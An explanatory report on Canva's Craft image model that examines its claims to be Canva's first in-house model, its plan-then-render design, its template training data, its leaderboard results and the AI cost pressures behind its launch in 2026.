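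This is a little surprising, since Canva had owned Phoenix for more than two years and Lucid Origin for more than one. The most likely explanation is quality, since five models ranked higher on the leaderboard and Canva may have wanted one of them for difficult requests from demanding business customers. Some suppliers' models may also have been better at particular jobs, such as changing one detail of an existing picture. In August 2026 Melanie Perkins, the chief executive, said Canva had been relying too heavily on frontier models, according to 송태섭. She was talking about AI tasks in general, so she probably meant language models too, but her remark suggests that Canva still depended on suppliers after buying Leonardo.

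Some of those suppliers are also Craft's competitors. posttoday listed Google and OpenAI among the companies Craft was challenging, and reported that Canva planned to make Craft available inside their chatbots, Gemini and ChatGPT.

### Was Craft Canva's first image model?

Whether Craft was Canva's first image model depends on how the claim is worded, and the press worded it in several ways. EconoTimes' *Canva Launches Craft Image Model That Plans Layouts Before Rendering* (2026) described Craft as Canva's first image model, without qualification. Read literally, this is wrong, because Canva had owned Phoenix since August 2024 and had advertised an image generator called Canva Lucid Origin since April 2026.

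The subheading of Hale's (2026) *Canva launches Craft* calls Craft the "first-ever publicly available image generation model", which is also inaccurate, at least in the ordinary sense of the words. Anyone with a free Canva account could use Phoenix in Dream Lab from October 2024, and by August 2025 any developer could call Phoenix or Lucid Origin through Cloudflare. The phrase may refer to Craft's availability through Canva's own public API, which would be a narrower claim about how Canva sells the model.

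Canva released its Design Model a year before Craft and had described it as a foundation model, so Europa Press' description of Craft as Canva's first foundation model is too broad. This holds even if Phoenix is counted as Leonardo's work, because the Design Model carried Canva's name from the beginning. The claim needs to specify image models.

*Canva、自社初の画像生成AIモデル「Craft」公開 構図を先に計画し2K出力* by 久遠 (2026) describes Craft as the first image-generation model that Canva developed itself. This is the most defensible version of the claim that Craft was Canva's first image model. Phoenix is easy to exclude because Leonardo finished it while still an independent company. Proteus does produce images, but it starts from an existing picture, so leaving it out is reasonable.

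Lucid Origin makes it hard to say whether Craft was the first image model from Canva's own lab. Leonardo released Lucid Origin a year into Canva's ownership, when every Leonardo researcher was working for a Canva subsidiary. It can be excluded only if Leonardo and Canva Research are treated as separate labs, but Leonardo's team had reportedly seeded the research unit that became, or at least overlapped with, Canva Research. Nobody has published the date when Leonardo's researchers joined that unit. If they were already part of it when they trained Lucid Origin, then Canva's lab had made an image model before Craft and released it under another brand. If they joined afterwards, Craft has a fair claim to be the lab's first.

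Canva hasn't been consistent about whether Leonardo's earlier work counts as its own. In April 2026 it apparently counted that work, since it listed Lucid Origin among its proprietary models and said that its first generation of models had taken more than two years to develop, a period that began before it owned Leonardo. In October it left that work out when it announced a first image model. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, because "proprietary" referred to ownership and "first" to who did the training. Still, each choice made the announcement more impressive.

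Despite these objections, a narrower claim is accurate, which is that Craft is the first text-to-image model that Canva has credited to Canva Research, described as trained from scratch, and released under Canva's name from the start. Lucid Origin doesn't meet this description, even if Leonardo did train it from scratch, because it came out as a Leonardo model and got Canva's name later.

### What "from scratch" leaves open

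Canva says it trained Craft from scratch, which would mean that Craft did not begin as a copy of Leonardo's Phoenix or Lucid Origin.

The claim is harder to interpret when a system contains several networks, as most image generators do. One network turns the prompt into numbers, another removes the noise, and often a third converts the compressed result into a full-size picture. Developers commonly train the second and use ready-made versions of the others. The first version of Stable Diffusion, for example, used a text encoder that OpenAI had trained. Craft also has a planning model, which must interpret written instructions to produce a layout. Companies usually get that ability by adapting an existing language model, since training one is expensive and many good ones have open weights. Canva's phrase might cover every part of Craft or only the part that generates images.

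A distilled network learns to imitate an older model, called its teacher. If the network starts from random weights, it is literally "trained from scratch", even though it gets most of its abilities from the teacher. Canva is using distillation to develop two faster versions of Craft, according to EconoTimes, but there is no report that it used Leonardo's models as teachers for Craft itself. Labs also commonly use older models in more limited ways, such as to write captions, generate extra training pictures of something their data lacks, or filter out bad examples.

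Training a large model also requires software that divides the work among many GPUs and recovers when some of them fail, a pipeline that removes duplicates and broken files from millions of examples, and tests to check whether a new version is better than the last. A team that had already trained Phoenix would have all of this, along with a sense of which settings make a training run collapse. EconoTimes also mentions a custom inference engine, the software that runs a finished model efficiently. Leonardo was serving millions of images a day within a year of opening its platform, so some of its engineers had experience with this kind of work.

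Not all of Leonardo's methods would have carried over to Craft. Photographs and paintings need captions, and good ones are hard to write automatically. Canva's templates are structured files that record the words, font and position of each text box, so they probably already contained much of the description Craft needed.

Outsiders can't compare the models' weights, because Leonardo's models are closed and Canva offers Craft only through Dream Lab and its API, which return only images. If the weights were open, outsiders could check part of the claim. Fine-tuning tends to leave most weights close to their starting values, so a copy of Phoenix would still have similar weights after quite a lot of further training. If the two networks had different architectures, Craft couldn't have begun as a straightforward copy of Phoenix.

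## How Craft works and how it performed in tests

Craft consists of two models. A planning model turns the prompt into a composition, and a rendering model then turns the composition into an image. Canva has explained this design only in outline, and the launch coverage doesn't include the size of either model or the format of the plan passed between them.

### From prompt to plan to picture

According to 송태섭's account of Canva's explanation, Craft's planning model first determines which elements to include in the picture, their sizes and their positions relative to each other. It also sets the position of any text and the visual hierarchy, the order in which a viewer should notice things. The rendering model then draws the image from this plan. Most other image generators go straight from the prompt to pixels.

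Suppose a café owner asks for a poster for the autumn menu with a pumpkin latte, the headline "Warm Up Here" and the opening hours, 7 to 4 daily. The prompt specifies the words and the drink, but not the size of the glass, the position of the headline or many other details. The table below shows an invented plan that fills these gaps. Craft's real plans may look quite different and may not be readable by people.

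| Element | Position | Share of poster | Order of attention | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline | Top, centred | 20% | 1 | "Warm Up Here" in thick cream letters |
| Latte | Just below the middle | 40% | 2 | Tall glass with foam and a little steam |
| Subheading | Under the headline | 5% | 3 | "Autumn menu" |
| Opening hours | Bottom, centred | 5% | 4 | "Open daily, 7 to 4" |
| Background | Whole poster | The rest | 5 | Dark wood and blurred leaves, plain behind the headline |

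The plain area in the last row keeps the leaves from making the headline hard to read. Commercial images often have requirements like this. An advertisement, in 송태섭's example, needs the product in a particular place, a legible headline and empty space for a line telling people what to do next.

If the rendering model is a diffusion model, the plan z is an extra input to the network, whose noise estimate becomes ε̂(x_t, t, c, z). The plan could help by reserving space for the headline from the start. In the first steps, the picture is nearly all noise and the network can determine only the broad shapes. Without a plan, it therefore sets the layout before any letters are legible, and may leave too little room for the headline.

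The whole system can be written as

p(x | c) = Σ_z p(z | c) · p(x | z, c)

The probability of getting picture x from prompt c is the sum, over all possible plans, of the probability of the plan given c times the probability that the renderer draws x from that plan. In practice, the system picks one plan and draws it. If the planning model leaves out the opening hours, for example, the renderer is unlikely to add them. The planning model may also specify an arrangement that the renderer draws badly.

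An image model can plan a design well and still misspell the words in it. In *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering* (2022), Liu, Garrette and colleagues traced many misspelled words in generated images to the network that reads the prompt. Such networks usually process text in chunks of several letters and pass on little information about the individual letters. Spelling improved when the researchers used a network that read one character at a time. Canva says Craft can write in 55 languages, but the coverage gives no error rates, so Craft may be much better at English than at Thai.

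### Earlier systems that planned first

The idea of planning a picture before drawing it is older than Craft. In *Inferring Semantic Layout for Hierarchical Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2018), Hong, Yang and colleagues used one network to turn a caption into a set of boxes, a second to outline the object in each box, and a third to generate the image.

Lian, Li and colleagues (2023) showed in *LLM-grounded Diffusion* that planning can help without new training. They had an ordinary language model convert a prompt into a list of captioned boxes, then steered an existing Stable Diffusion model so that each object appeared in its box. Their method roughly doubled the original model's average accuracy on prompts that image generators often got wrong, such as those asking for an exact number of objects or for one object to the left of another.

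Canva could therefore have added a planner to Phoenix or Lucid Origin without training a new image model. But a renderer trained to work from plans from the start should follow them more closely than one that engineers steer only after training.

Two other systems from 2023 are closer to Canva's business. *TextDiffuser*, by Chen, Huang and colleagues, planned only the lettering. One network set the position of each word, and a diffusion model generated a picture with the words in those positions. *COLE*, by Jia, Li and colleagues, used a language model to expand a short brief into a structured design plan, generated the pictures with diffusion models, and kept the text separate so that users could edit it. COLE's output resembles the Canva Design Model's, while Craft renders its letters as pixels, as TextDiffuser did.

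These precedents don't show how much the planning stage contributes to Craft's results. Craft's layouts might be good mainly because the training data was full of good layouts. To find out, Canva would have to train the same renderer on the same data without plans and compare the results.

### Flat output and Magic Layers

Craft produces flat images at up to 2K resolution, in more than 30 aspect ratios. "2K" usually means about 2,000 pixels on the longer side. A 2,048 by 2,048 image has 4.2 million pixels, more than three times as many as images from Canva's Dream Lab had in 2024, but fewer than the 5 million that Leonardo's Phoenix 1.0 could already produce. On an A4 poster, 2,048 pixels along the longer side come to about 175 per inch, while print shops often ask for 300. The café's headline would look fine in the window, but small print might look soft.

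After generating an image, a user can turn it into an editable design with Magic Layers, Canva's tool for separating a flat picture into its elements. Any such tool has to find the outline of each object, recognize the text and match it to a font, and generate the background hidden behind the objects. If the café changes its closing time to 5, the owner can retype that line instead of generating a new poster, which might show a different glass. This addresses a complaint from Open Magazine, relayed by 송태섭, that even a small edit with a general image model can change parts of the picture the user wanted to keep.

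Craft plans a design as separate elements and draws them as one picture, which Magic Layers then separates again. Drawing everything together lets steam drift across the headline and the letters catch the light from a window, which is hard to do with separate layers. The disadvantage is that Magic Layers may get the font wrong, or what was behind the glass. Craft's plan would be useful for separating the elements because it records the words and their positions, but it isn't clear from the coverage whether Magic Layers receives it.

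EconoTimes reported that Craft is available worldwide in Dream Lab and that developers can use it through a public API. Canva plans to support the model in its MCP server, according to 久遠. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way for chatbots to use outside tools, so this is probably how Canva intends to bring Craft to ChatGPT and Gemini.

### How Canva trained Craft

Canva said it had trained Craft on millions of human-made templates from its own content library. They included posters, presentations, menus, infographics and social media posts, most of which contain a lot of text. 송태섭 relayed Open Magazine's explanation that templates hold information about typography, spacing and alignment that a finished photograph doesn't.

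Templates are especially convenient for training a two-stage model. For each one, Canva could export the finished image, read the plan directly from the file, and have another model write a prompt that might have led to it. The planning model would then learn to predict the plan z from the prompt c, and the renderer would learn to draw the image x from both. A company that has only finished posters must detect the text and objects in each one, and its detector will make mistakes. Canva has not described its procedure in this detail, but it probably used the structure of its own files.

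Millions of examples is a small number for an image model. The first version of Stable Diffusion was trained on about two billion captioned pictures. Chen, Yu and colleagues later trained *PixArt-α* (2023) on about 25 million images, though they started from a network already trained to generate images using a standard set of labelled photographs. Canva could also get many examples from each template, since a single presentation may have 20 pages and Canva could change the photographs, colors and words. Templates may have supplied most of Craft's pre-training data, or Canva may have trained the model on a broader set of images first and then used the templates to teach it design.

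Canva then used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of the desired output, which here would mean especially good designs. In reinforcement learning, the model makes several pictures for a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes pictures like the highly rated ones more likely. This method doesn't need a correct picture for each prompt.

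The scores often come from a second network, called a reward model, that has learned from people's choices between two pictures. If the reward model gives scores r_A and r_B to pictures A and B, the usual formula for the chance that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Engineers fit the reward model so that these probabilities match the choices people made. They then train the image model to raise its average score, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behavior. Without the penalty, the model tends to exploit flaws in the scoring. For example, if designers slightly preferred warm colors, the model might, with enough training, make every poster orange.

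Canva said professional designers had given feedback on Craft, and this feedback could have supplied such choices. 송태섭 mentions it alongside reinforcement learning but does not say that the feedback was used in it. The designers may instead have picked examples for fine-tuning or pointed out faults to the engineers.

Besides writing its own inference engine to speed up Craft, Canva is distilling the model into two faster versions, Craft-fast and Craft-ultrafast. A diffusion model that takes 25 steps and runs its network twice per step needs 50 passes to make one picture, while a distilled version that takes 4 steps with one pass each needs 4.

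The user's total wait would shrink by less than that ratio, because the planning model also takes time. The coverage gives no timings for Craft, but if planning took, for example, 2 seconds and drawing took 10, making the drawing more than 12 times faster would cut it to 0.8 seconds and the total from 12 seconds to 2.8, which is only about 4 times faster. Canva would therefore also need a quick planner for a version it could reasonably call ultrafast.

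### Did Craft train on photographs?

After the launch, some readers probably believed that Craft had been trained without any photographs. gen-ai.news' *Canva Releases AI Image Generator That Wasn’t Trained on Photographs* (2026), which appears to summarise a PetaPixel article, contrasted Craft with Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Adobe Firefly, which were all trained on large collections of photographs and other images. It added that Canva's approach avoided some of the copyright concerns about such models.

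Canva's claim was weaker. According to 송태섭, the company said it had trained Craft on templates rather than *mainly* on photographs, so the training data could still have included a fair number of photographs. The headline of Hale's article, "trained on human-designed templates", is closer to what Canva said.

Templates also contain photographs. A restaurant menu usually has pictures of food, and a real estate advertisement has a picture of a house. A model that learns to reproduce those templates also learns to reproduce their photographs. Canva also had access to many other photographs through Pexels and Pixabay, though there are no reports that it used them for Craft.

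The test results make the literal reading of the headline very hard to believe. Canva reported that Craft ranked first for portraits and for landscapes in public voting. To draw a convincing face, a network has to learn how skin reflects light and how hair falls, which it can hardly do from headlines and colored boxes. gen-ai.news expected Craft to be better at graphic design than at photorealism, but the voters who ranked it first for portraits were probably judging many photorealistic images.

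### What the template makers agreed to

Training on its own library gives Canva a better legal position than training on images from the open web, but how much better depends on its agreements with the people who made the templates. Some templates come from Canva's staff, who would normally have no say in how the company uses their work. Others come from outside designers and photographers, who upload material for Canva's customers through the Creators program.

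Canva said its earlier AI tools were not trained on the creators' work. Plagiarism Today's *Canva Launches New Suite of AI-Powered Design Tools* reported this when Magic Studio launched in 2023, and noted that Canva had not disclosed what its in-house tools were trained on. At the same time, Canva was expanding the Creators program to include AI training. It committed US$200 million over three years to content and AI royalties for creators, and said it would train only on the work of those who consented.

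By 2023 Canva had a program for getting creators' permission for something like Craft, and it's reasonable to suppose that Canva used it. But the coverage doesn't connect the program with Craft, or give details of how many of the millions of templates came from creators who had agreed or what those creators received. The terms matter because a designer who agreed in 2023 to help improve Canva's tools may not have pictured a model that makes finished posters without a template.

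A template can also have more than one owner. If a designer put another person's photograph in a menu template, the designer's consent wouldn't necessarily cover the photograph. Canva may have licensed it under a separate agreement with the photographer or a stock library. gen-ai.news' point about copyright is therefore only partly right, because templates have some of the same problems.

Some customers need more certainty about training data than Canva has offered in the past. Open.Ed's *Creating OERs & Canva Gen AI Features*, a University of Edinburgh guide for staff who make free teaching materials, advised using generated images only if the model had been trained on material whose creators had consented. Canva told users that it was trying to train on material it had permission to use, but that it also used partners' open-source models. Open.Ed concluded that the legal status of images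 from Canva's tools was uncertain.

A model trained from scratch on licensed templates would remove much of this doubt. Some would remain if Canva built the planning model from someone else's language model or used an outside model to write the captions. Canva's statement about templates is at least more specific than Leonardo's 2024 answer about its training data.

### Canva's disclosure beside a full technical report

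Other labs have published far more about how they built image models. In August 2025, the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba released the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* along with the model's weights. The report gives the size of the main network, 20 billion weights, and names the ready-made language model that processes the prompts. It also breaks down the training data: about 55% of the images were in a broad category the team called nature, 27% were in design (including posters, slides and artwork), 13% showed people, and 5% were synthetic images of text that the team made with ordinary software rather than another AI model.

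Equivalent figures for Craft would settle most of the argument about photographs, and a list of its components would show which parts Canva trained itself. The Qwen report also described the team's reinforcement learning methods, so other researchers could try them.

Canva also disclosed little about its Design Model in 2025. The Letter Two described it as proprietary and medium-sized, and reported that Canva would not say how many weights the model had or share any benchmark results. Danny Wu said only that it was much smaller than the largest language models. Canva did publish results for Craft, but they were mostly ranks.

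There are ordinary commercial reasons for this. Alibaba gave its model away, and a detailed report encouraged people to adopt it. Canva sells access to Craft and competes with companies that could copy a good method for training on templates. But outside researchers can't check a method that Canva keeps to itself, so the tests are the main evidence about the model.

### Canva's internal comparison

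Canva first tested Craft in-house against leading rivals. Designers and researchers judged more than 25,000 pairs of images, each with one image from Craft and one from another model.

A test with 25,000 comparisons can measure a preference very precisely. If judges chose Craft in a share p of n independent comparisons, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n). With n = 25,000 and p near one half, it is about 0.3 percentage points. Even if Canva had split the comparisons equally among five rivals, the standard error for each would be about 0.7 points. However, 송태섭's article gives only the number of comparisons, not the share that Craft won.

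A precise result could still be misleading. Canva ran the evaluation that the judges took part in, and its researchers may have recognized Craft's style even if nobody told them which model made each image. Canva also chose the prompts. A set full of posters and menus would fairly reflect what Canva's customers want, but it would also suit a model trained on templates and wouldn't show how Craft compares on other work.

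The training and the test could also have overlapped. If the designers who judged these pairs also supplied the feedback for reinforcement learning, Canva would have trained Craft to please the same people who later graded it, while rival models were trained on other people's tastes. Craft would then have had an advantage even on entirely new prompts. Canva may well have avoided this by using separate groups of designers for training and testing.

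### How DesignArena turns votes into ranks

DesignArena avoids some of these problems because its votes come from the public. A site of this kind usually converts the votes into ratings with the Elo system, which comes from chess, or with a close relative called the Bradley–Terry model. In both, the expected chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

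If A leads by 50 points, the exponent is −50/400 = −0.125, and 10^−0.125 is about 0.75. A's chance of winning a vote is then 1/1.75, or about 57%. A would lose about 43 of every 100 votes, so a voter who saw only a few pairs could easily think that B was better. The reward model's formula uses the same curve with a different scale.

In the Elo system, each vote moves the ratings by K · (S − P), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, P is the expected chance of winning, and K scales the change. With K = 10, the favorite in this example gains about 4.3 points if it wins and drops about 5.7 if it loses. A Bradley–Terry calculation instead fits all the votes at once, so their order doesn't matter.

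The smaller a model's lead, the more votes it takes to confirm. A 57% win rate is two standard errors above an even split after about 200 votes between the two models. A 10-point rating lead corresponds to a win rate of only 51.4%, which needs about 4,800 votes to meet the same standard. Neighboring models on a leaderboard are often this close, so a model can move up or down a place by luck.

### Craft's positions

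Canva said Craft debuted as the fourth-ranked image model on DesignArena, and that the result made Canva Research the second-ranked lab. Both can be true because one lab can have several models on the list. If DesignArena ranks each lab by its best model, all three models above Craft must have come from a single lab. The lab ranking comes from the same votes and depends on how many models the leading lab entered, so it adds no new evidence about Craft's quality.

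Canva also reported that Craft ranked first of 87 models for people and portraits, first of 85 for landscapes and nature, second for abstract images and patterns, and fourth for products.

None of these categories directly tests what Canva built Craft to do. Portraits and landscapes, for example, usually don't need space for a headline or opening hours. The product category is the closest to advertising, and Craft ranked lower there than in the other three. DesignArena may not have a category for posters, or Canva may have preferred to publicize its first places. Either way, the ranks are much stronger evidence that Craft makes attractive pictures than that planning gives it an advantage in layout.

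Ranks also don't show how large the differences are. Craft could be 3 points behind the third-place model or 60, and its lead in portraits could be just as narrow. Each category ranking uses only some of the votes, so it is less certain than the overall ranking. A model that competes in many categories also has more chances to come first in one.

Public voting also has weaknesses. Voters choose between finished pictures that they don't have to use, so they may notice a beautiful latte on a poster before they notice that the opening hours are wrong. They also don't try to edit the pictures, and Canva hopes that editing with Magic Layers will set Craft apart.

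A lab can sometimes improve its rank by testing many variants of a model and publishing only the best score, which reflects luck as well as quality. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a similar site for language models, before one release. DesignArena is a different site, and there is no evidence that Canva did this, but some caution about a new model's first rank is reasonable.

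송태섭 pointed out that all of these ranks came from Canva, and Open Magazine advised readers to treat them as the company's claims, not as a universal measure of ability. That caution is sensible, though Canva is unlikely to have misreported the ranks because DesignArena's leaderboard is public. The ranks also date from Craft's debut in October 2026, and a strong new model from another lab could push Craft down.

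### Comparing Craft with Leonardo's models

Craft is hard to compare with Leonardo's earlier models. Lucid Origin reportedly ranked sixth on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, and Craft ranked fourth on DesignArena 14 months later. The two sites have different voters and prompts, and the competing models had changed a great deal in the meantime, so the ranks don't show a gain of two places. The sites' ratings can't be compared either, because only differences between ratings on the same site are meaningful. Adding 100 points to every model's rating on one site wouldn't change the predicted result of any matchup there.

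Craft and Lucid Origin would be fairly easy to compare directly, because developers can call both. Anyone could run the same prompts through each model and ask people to choose between the images without knowing which model made them. With 500 votes, a lead of about 30 Elo points would be distinguishable from chance. The test would show how much Canva's image generation had improved since Leonardo's last well-known model, but not who was responsible. A large improvement could come from Leonardo's researchers having more computing power, from Canva's templates, or from people who joined later.

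Canva promotes Craft's lettering and layouts much as Leonardo promoted those of its own models, but most companies that sell image generators for business use also promote these features.

Craft's success with portraits is more interesting, because training on menus and presentations doesn't obviously explain it. The Leonardo team's years of experience with pictures of people may have helped. The photographs inside the templates may have helped too, as may Canva's photo libraries, if Canva used them.

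The documented connection between Leonardo's models and Canva's is ownership. In October 2025, a year before Craft, The Letter Two reported that Canva offered Lucid Origin and attributed the model to the previous year's acquisition of Leonardo. Canva also put Craft in Dream Lab, the tool it had launched with Phoenix. Craft therefore joined a line of products that began with Leonardo, but these facts don't show that it reuses data, code or a network from the older models.

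Outsiders could look for evidence in the models' images even without the weights. Researchers in image forensics have found that generators leave faint, regular patterns in their output. If Craft's and Lucid Origin's images had the same patterns, the two models might share a decoder, the network that produces the full-size picture. But a match could also mean that Leonardo and Canva Research had each chosen the same ready-made decoder.

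## What costs and finances show about why Canva built its own model

Canva had a financial argument for owning its models before its AI costs became a public problem. In Gordon's *Canva debuts a new suite of agentic tools* (2026), published in April, chief operating officer Cliff Obrecht said a company can fund its users with venture capital for only so long. He said that with 265 million monthly users, "we have to own our models" and the infrastructure that runs them. Less than four months later, Canva cut its growth forecast because AI had cost far more than it expected.

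### The forecast cut

In early August, Canva's chief executive, Melanie Perkins, lowered the company's forecast for annual revenue growth from 30% to 20%. She said that the average AI task had cost too much and that Canva had depended too heavily on frontier models, the most capable models from the leading AI labs. 송태섭 reported these remarks, drawing on Startup Daily's article about Craft. Canva has given its 2025 revenue as both US$3.5 billion and US$4 billion, so the cut of ten percentage points equals roughly US$350 million to US$400 million in revenue.

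Canva's revenue forecast fell because high costs led the company to hold back the product that was supposed to bring in new revenue. Bratton (2026), in The Information's *Figma, Canva Showing Growing Pains of AI Pivot*, reported that Canva had expected its AI rollout to attract paying subscribers, then slowed it when demand was higher and more expensive to serve than planned.

In an email quoted in Osmonbekov's *Canva was the rare startup that grew fast and made money* (2026), Perkins said that demand for the new features had "significantly exceeded" expectations, and that Canva chose to rebuild the system and lower its costs before offering the features more widely. Second-quarter revenue still rose 25.2% from a year earlier, to US$921.9 million, though Dina (2026) noted in *Canva's backers cut $7.1bn as the AI bill comes due* that this missed Canva's internal target.

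Free users made the problem worse. Before generative AI, another free user cost Canva very little, since showing an existing template takes almost no computing. Every AI request needs new computation, whether or not the user pays. Obrecht told colleagues that AI had sharply raised the cost of serving free users, according to 董's *AI应用公司毛利故事遭遇首次"体检"*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn that relayed reporting by The Information.

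### Why the published valuations differ

Investors responded to the forecast by marking Canva down. Coverage of Craft's launch gave two different sets of figures for the markdown, both correct because they describe different valuations.

Two early investors, Blackbird and Airtree, cut the value of their Canva holdings by 17% after commissioning outside assessments, as State of AI's *AI Cost Canva $7 Billion and Its 2026 Listing* (2026) reported. Canva also has its own independent valuation, which sets the price at which employees can sell shares. The index provider MSCI used brokers' quotes to reach a figure lower than both, according to Gordon's *Canva admits it 'jumped the gun' on AI* (2026).

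| Valuation | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackbird and Airtree's mark | US$42bn | US$34.9bn | 17% |
| Canva's own valuation | US$38.9bn | US$31bn | 20% |
| MSCI's estimate | None reported | US$27.5bn | Unknown |

Many headlines added to the confusion by giving the investors' cut of US$7.1 billion in Australian dollars, as about A$10 billion. Shilovsky (2026), in *Question marks over valuation as Canva makes AI pivot*, reported that Canva's own valuation fell from US$40 billion to US$31 billion, probably rounding the first number.

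As Dina pointed out, nobody bought or sold Canva at any of the lower prices. The US$42 billion figure came from the price in a 2025 employee share sale. MSCI's US$27.5 billion is about a third lower, but part of that gap may come from the change of method rather than a fall in value.

The valuations are poor evidence about Craft because investors were lowering their valuations of many software companies in 2026. Figma, Canva's publicly traded competitor, also forecast slower growth that August. The valuations do show why Canva wanted to show investors that it was controlling its AI costs before a stock market listing. Shilovsky reported that Canva had considered listing in 2027. But Gary Tian, a finance professor at Macquarie University, told Shilovsky that Canva was profitable and had no urgent need to raise money. It could therefore afford to train a large model.

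### From the slower rollout to Cora

In September Cameron Adams, Canva's third co-founder, discussed the slowdown with Creative Bloq. *Why Canva hit the brakes on its huge AI rollout* (John, 2026) presented his advice to look beyond the hype around the biggest AI models as a lesson for other brands. This fits Perkins' complaint that Canva had relied too much on frontier models. The advice also suited Canva, which was about to launch its own model.

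On 8 December Canva began releasing Cora, a single AI agent that creates and edits designs across its products. The April assistant, Canva AI 2.0, had used more than a dozen specialized agents. In *Canva unveils 'breakthrough' new AI assistant*, John (2026) asked whether Cora could turn the company around after a "profoundly difficult" year.

Obrecht's explanation of that year was harsher than the one Perkins had given in August. "The product quality just wasn't there," he told Gordon. Canva had not understood how heavily free users would use the AI features, and too few of those users went on to pay. Obrecht said Canva would probably have accepted the extra cost if the product had been excellent and people had used it a lot.

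This can be reconciled with Perkins's statement that demand had been higher than expected if many free users tried the features but few subscribed. As an invented example, if 1,000 free users each cost Canva 50 US cents a month in AI, and 20 of them subscribe at US$15 a month because of the features, Canva spends US$500 a month to gain US$300. If better results led 40 people to subscribe, the same spending would bring in US$600. Canva can therefore fix the problem by making AI cheaper or by making it good enough to sell more subscriptions, and an in-house image model could help with either.

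### How many images would pay for a model

Canva has not published what Craft cost to develop or what it costs to run, so every number in the following example is invented. Suppose that developing a model costs US$30 million, that a supplier charges 4 cents an image, and that Canva can run its own model for 1.5 cents. Each image then saves 2.5 cents, and the model pays for itself after

US$30,000,000 / US$0.025 = 1.2 billion images

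Canva's users could plausibly generate 1.2 billion images. Leonardo's users reached 4.5 million images a day in its first year, a rate that would produce 1.2 billion in about nine months. Canva has far more users than Leonardo had, though it hasn't said how many images they generate.

The result depends heavily on the supplier's price, which Canva doesn't control.

| Invented case | Supplier's price | Canva's running cost | Saving per image | Images needed to recover US$30m |
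|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 4 cents | 1.5 cents | 2.5 cents | 1.2 billion |
| Supplier halves its price | 2 cents | 1.5 cents | 0.5 cents | 6 billion |
| Canva speeds up its model | 4 cents | 0.5 cents | 3.5 cents | About 860 million |
| Supplier cuts its price to 1 cent | 1 cent | 1.5 cents | None | Never |

If the supplier halves its price, the saving falls by four-fifths and the break-even point is five times as far away. A company that trains its own model is betting that it will recover its money before suppliers cut their prices much and before the model is out of date. An image model may be out of date in only a year or two.

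The example also makes Craft look better by comparing it with a supplier's model, when Canva already had Lucid Origin, which it had advertised as very cheap to run. If Lucid Origin could have handled 80% of the images as cheaply as Craft, Craft would save the 2.5 cents per image on only the other 20%. Canva's users would then have to make 6 billion images in total before Craft paid for itself. At 4.5 million a day, this would take more than three and a half years, and Canva would surely have replaced Craft by then.

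So cost alone justifies Craft only if Lucid Origin's quality fell short on a large share of requests.

### Image models and the language models behind the assistant

In her remark about frontier models, Perkins didn't specify what those models did. Canva's assistant needs a language model to interpret the request, decide which tools to use, write the text and check the result. It may need an image model once or twice, or not at all. Much of what people make in Canva contains more words than pictures. *Canva's productivity push is starting to gain traction* (Gordon, 2026) reports that they had created 4.5 billion presentations and 1.4 billion documents by September.

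Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a request for a poster costs 20 cents, of which 16 cents pay for the language model and 4 cents for the picture. Replacing the supplier's image model with one that costs 1.5 cents would reduce the total to 17.5 cents, a saving of 12.5%. Even a free image model would save only 20%. To cut the total by 90%, Canva would also have to spend less on the language model, by using a smaller one, calling it less often or sending it less text each time.

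By 12 August Canva had cut its cost per task by nearly 90% since April, Perkins told Osmonbekov. Perkins attributed the reduction to a rebuilt architecture and lower unit costs. Craft came out on 22 October, so it can't have contributed unless Canva was already using an early version. In December Canva claimed a cut of more than 90% in the cost of delivering AI. Craft could therefore have added little to the percentage, but near 90% even a small addition can greatly reduce the remaining cost. If a task originally cost 100 cents, going from 11 cents to 9 makes it 18% cheaper.

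Canva's total bill fell by less than its cost per task, because people used the new assistant more. Perkins said its users were creating three times as many designs as users of the previous version. If each design needed the same number of tasks, a tenth of the cost per task and three times as many designs would bring the bill for the same group of users to 30% of the original. This is a rough estimate, because the two figures have different starting points. A wider rollout would raise the bill by adding more users.

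Canva's April claims of cheaper in-house models were about pictures and video. *Canva's Cameron Adams*, a reposted interview from that month, quotes Obrecht as saying that Canva's "fission models" cost five to thirty times less than frontier models, which let the company give more to free users. "Fission" is almost certainly a mistranscription of "vision". If Canva was already using these models widely, images can't have been the main cause of that summer's costs.

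But Canva may not have been using its own models widely. 董 reported that the in-house models, which Canva described as faster and cheaper for images and video, had missed the AI rollout, so Canva had to use more expensive outside models. This is hard to reconcile with Canva's April announcement that Lucid Origin and two other models were part of the new assistant. Canva may have lacked the computing capacity to run them for everyone, or their output may not have been good enough for all the assistant's tasks. The assistant was also still a research preview in April, so Canva could have announced the models without using them at full scale.

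Canva has not published how much of its AI spending goes to language and how much to images. The early cost reduction suggests that most of the savings came from outside Craft, most likely from language models. Craft may still have replaced some expensive images from suppliers.

### Whether cost pressure led to Craft

Canva probably started work on Craft well before August, so launching it in the middle of the company's financial difficulties doesn't show that the model was a response to them. The Australian Financial Review reported the forecast cut on 3 August, a little over eleven weeks before the launch, which would be a very short time to design, train and test a new two-stage image model. Startup Daily, as relayed by 송태섭, put the gap at ten weeks.

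The April announcements suggest that Canva started earlier. Constellation Research reported that month that Canva was building its own training systems, large-scale reinforcement learning and faster inference, and Canva later used reinforcement learning and a custom inference engine for Craft. Liz Miller, an analyst at the firm, thought that buying Leonardo had given Canva the research team on which it built its AI strategy. Canva and Leonardo had planned joint work on foundation models as early as 2024.

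The August crisis therefore can't be the origin of Canva's decision to train models, but cost still could be. Obrecht was already making the cost argument in April, and any company with hundreds of millions of users could have predicted that AI would be expensive to provide. Canva may have begun Craft because it expected high bills, then hurried to finish it when the bills were even higher. Perkins' promise to investors would have given the company a reason to move researchers and GPUs to the project, or to announce the model as soon as it was presentable.

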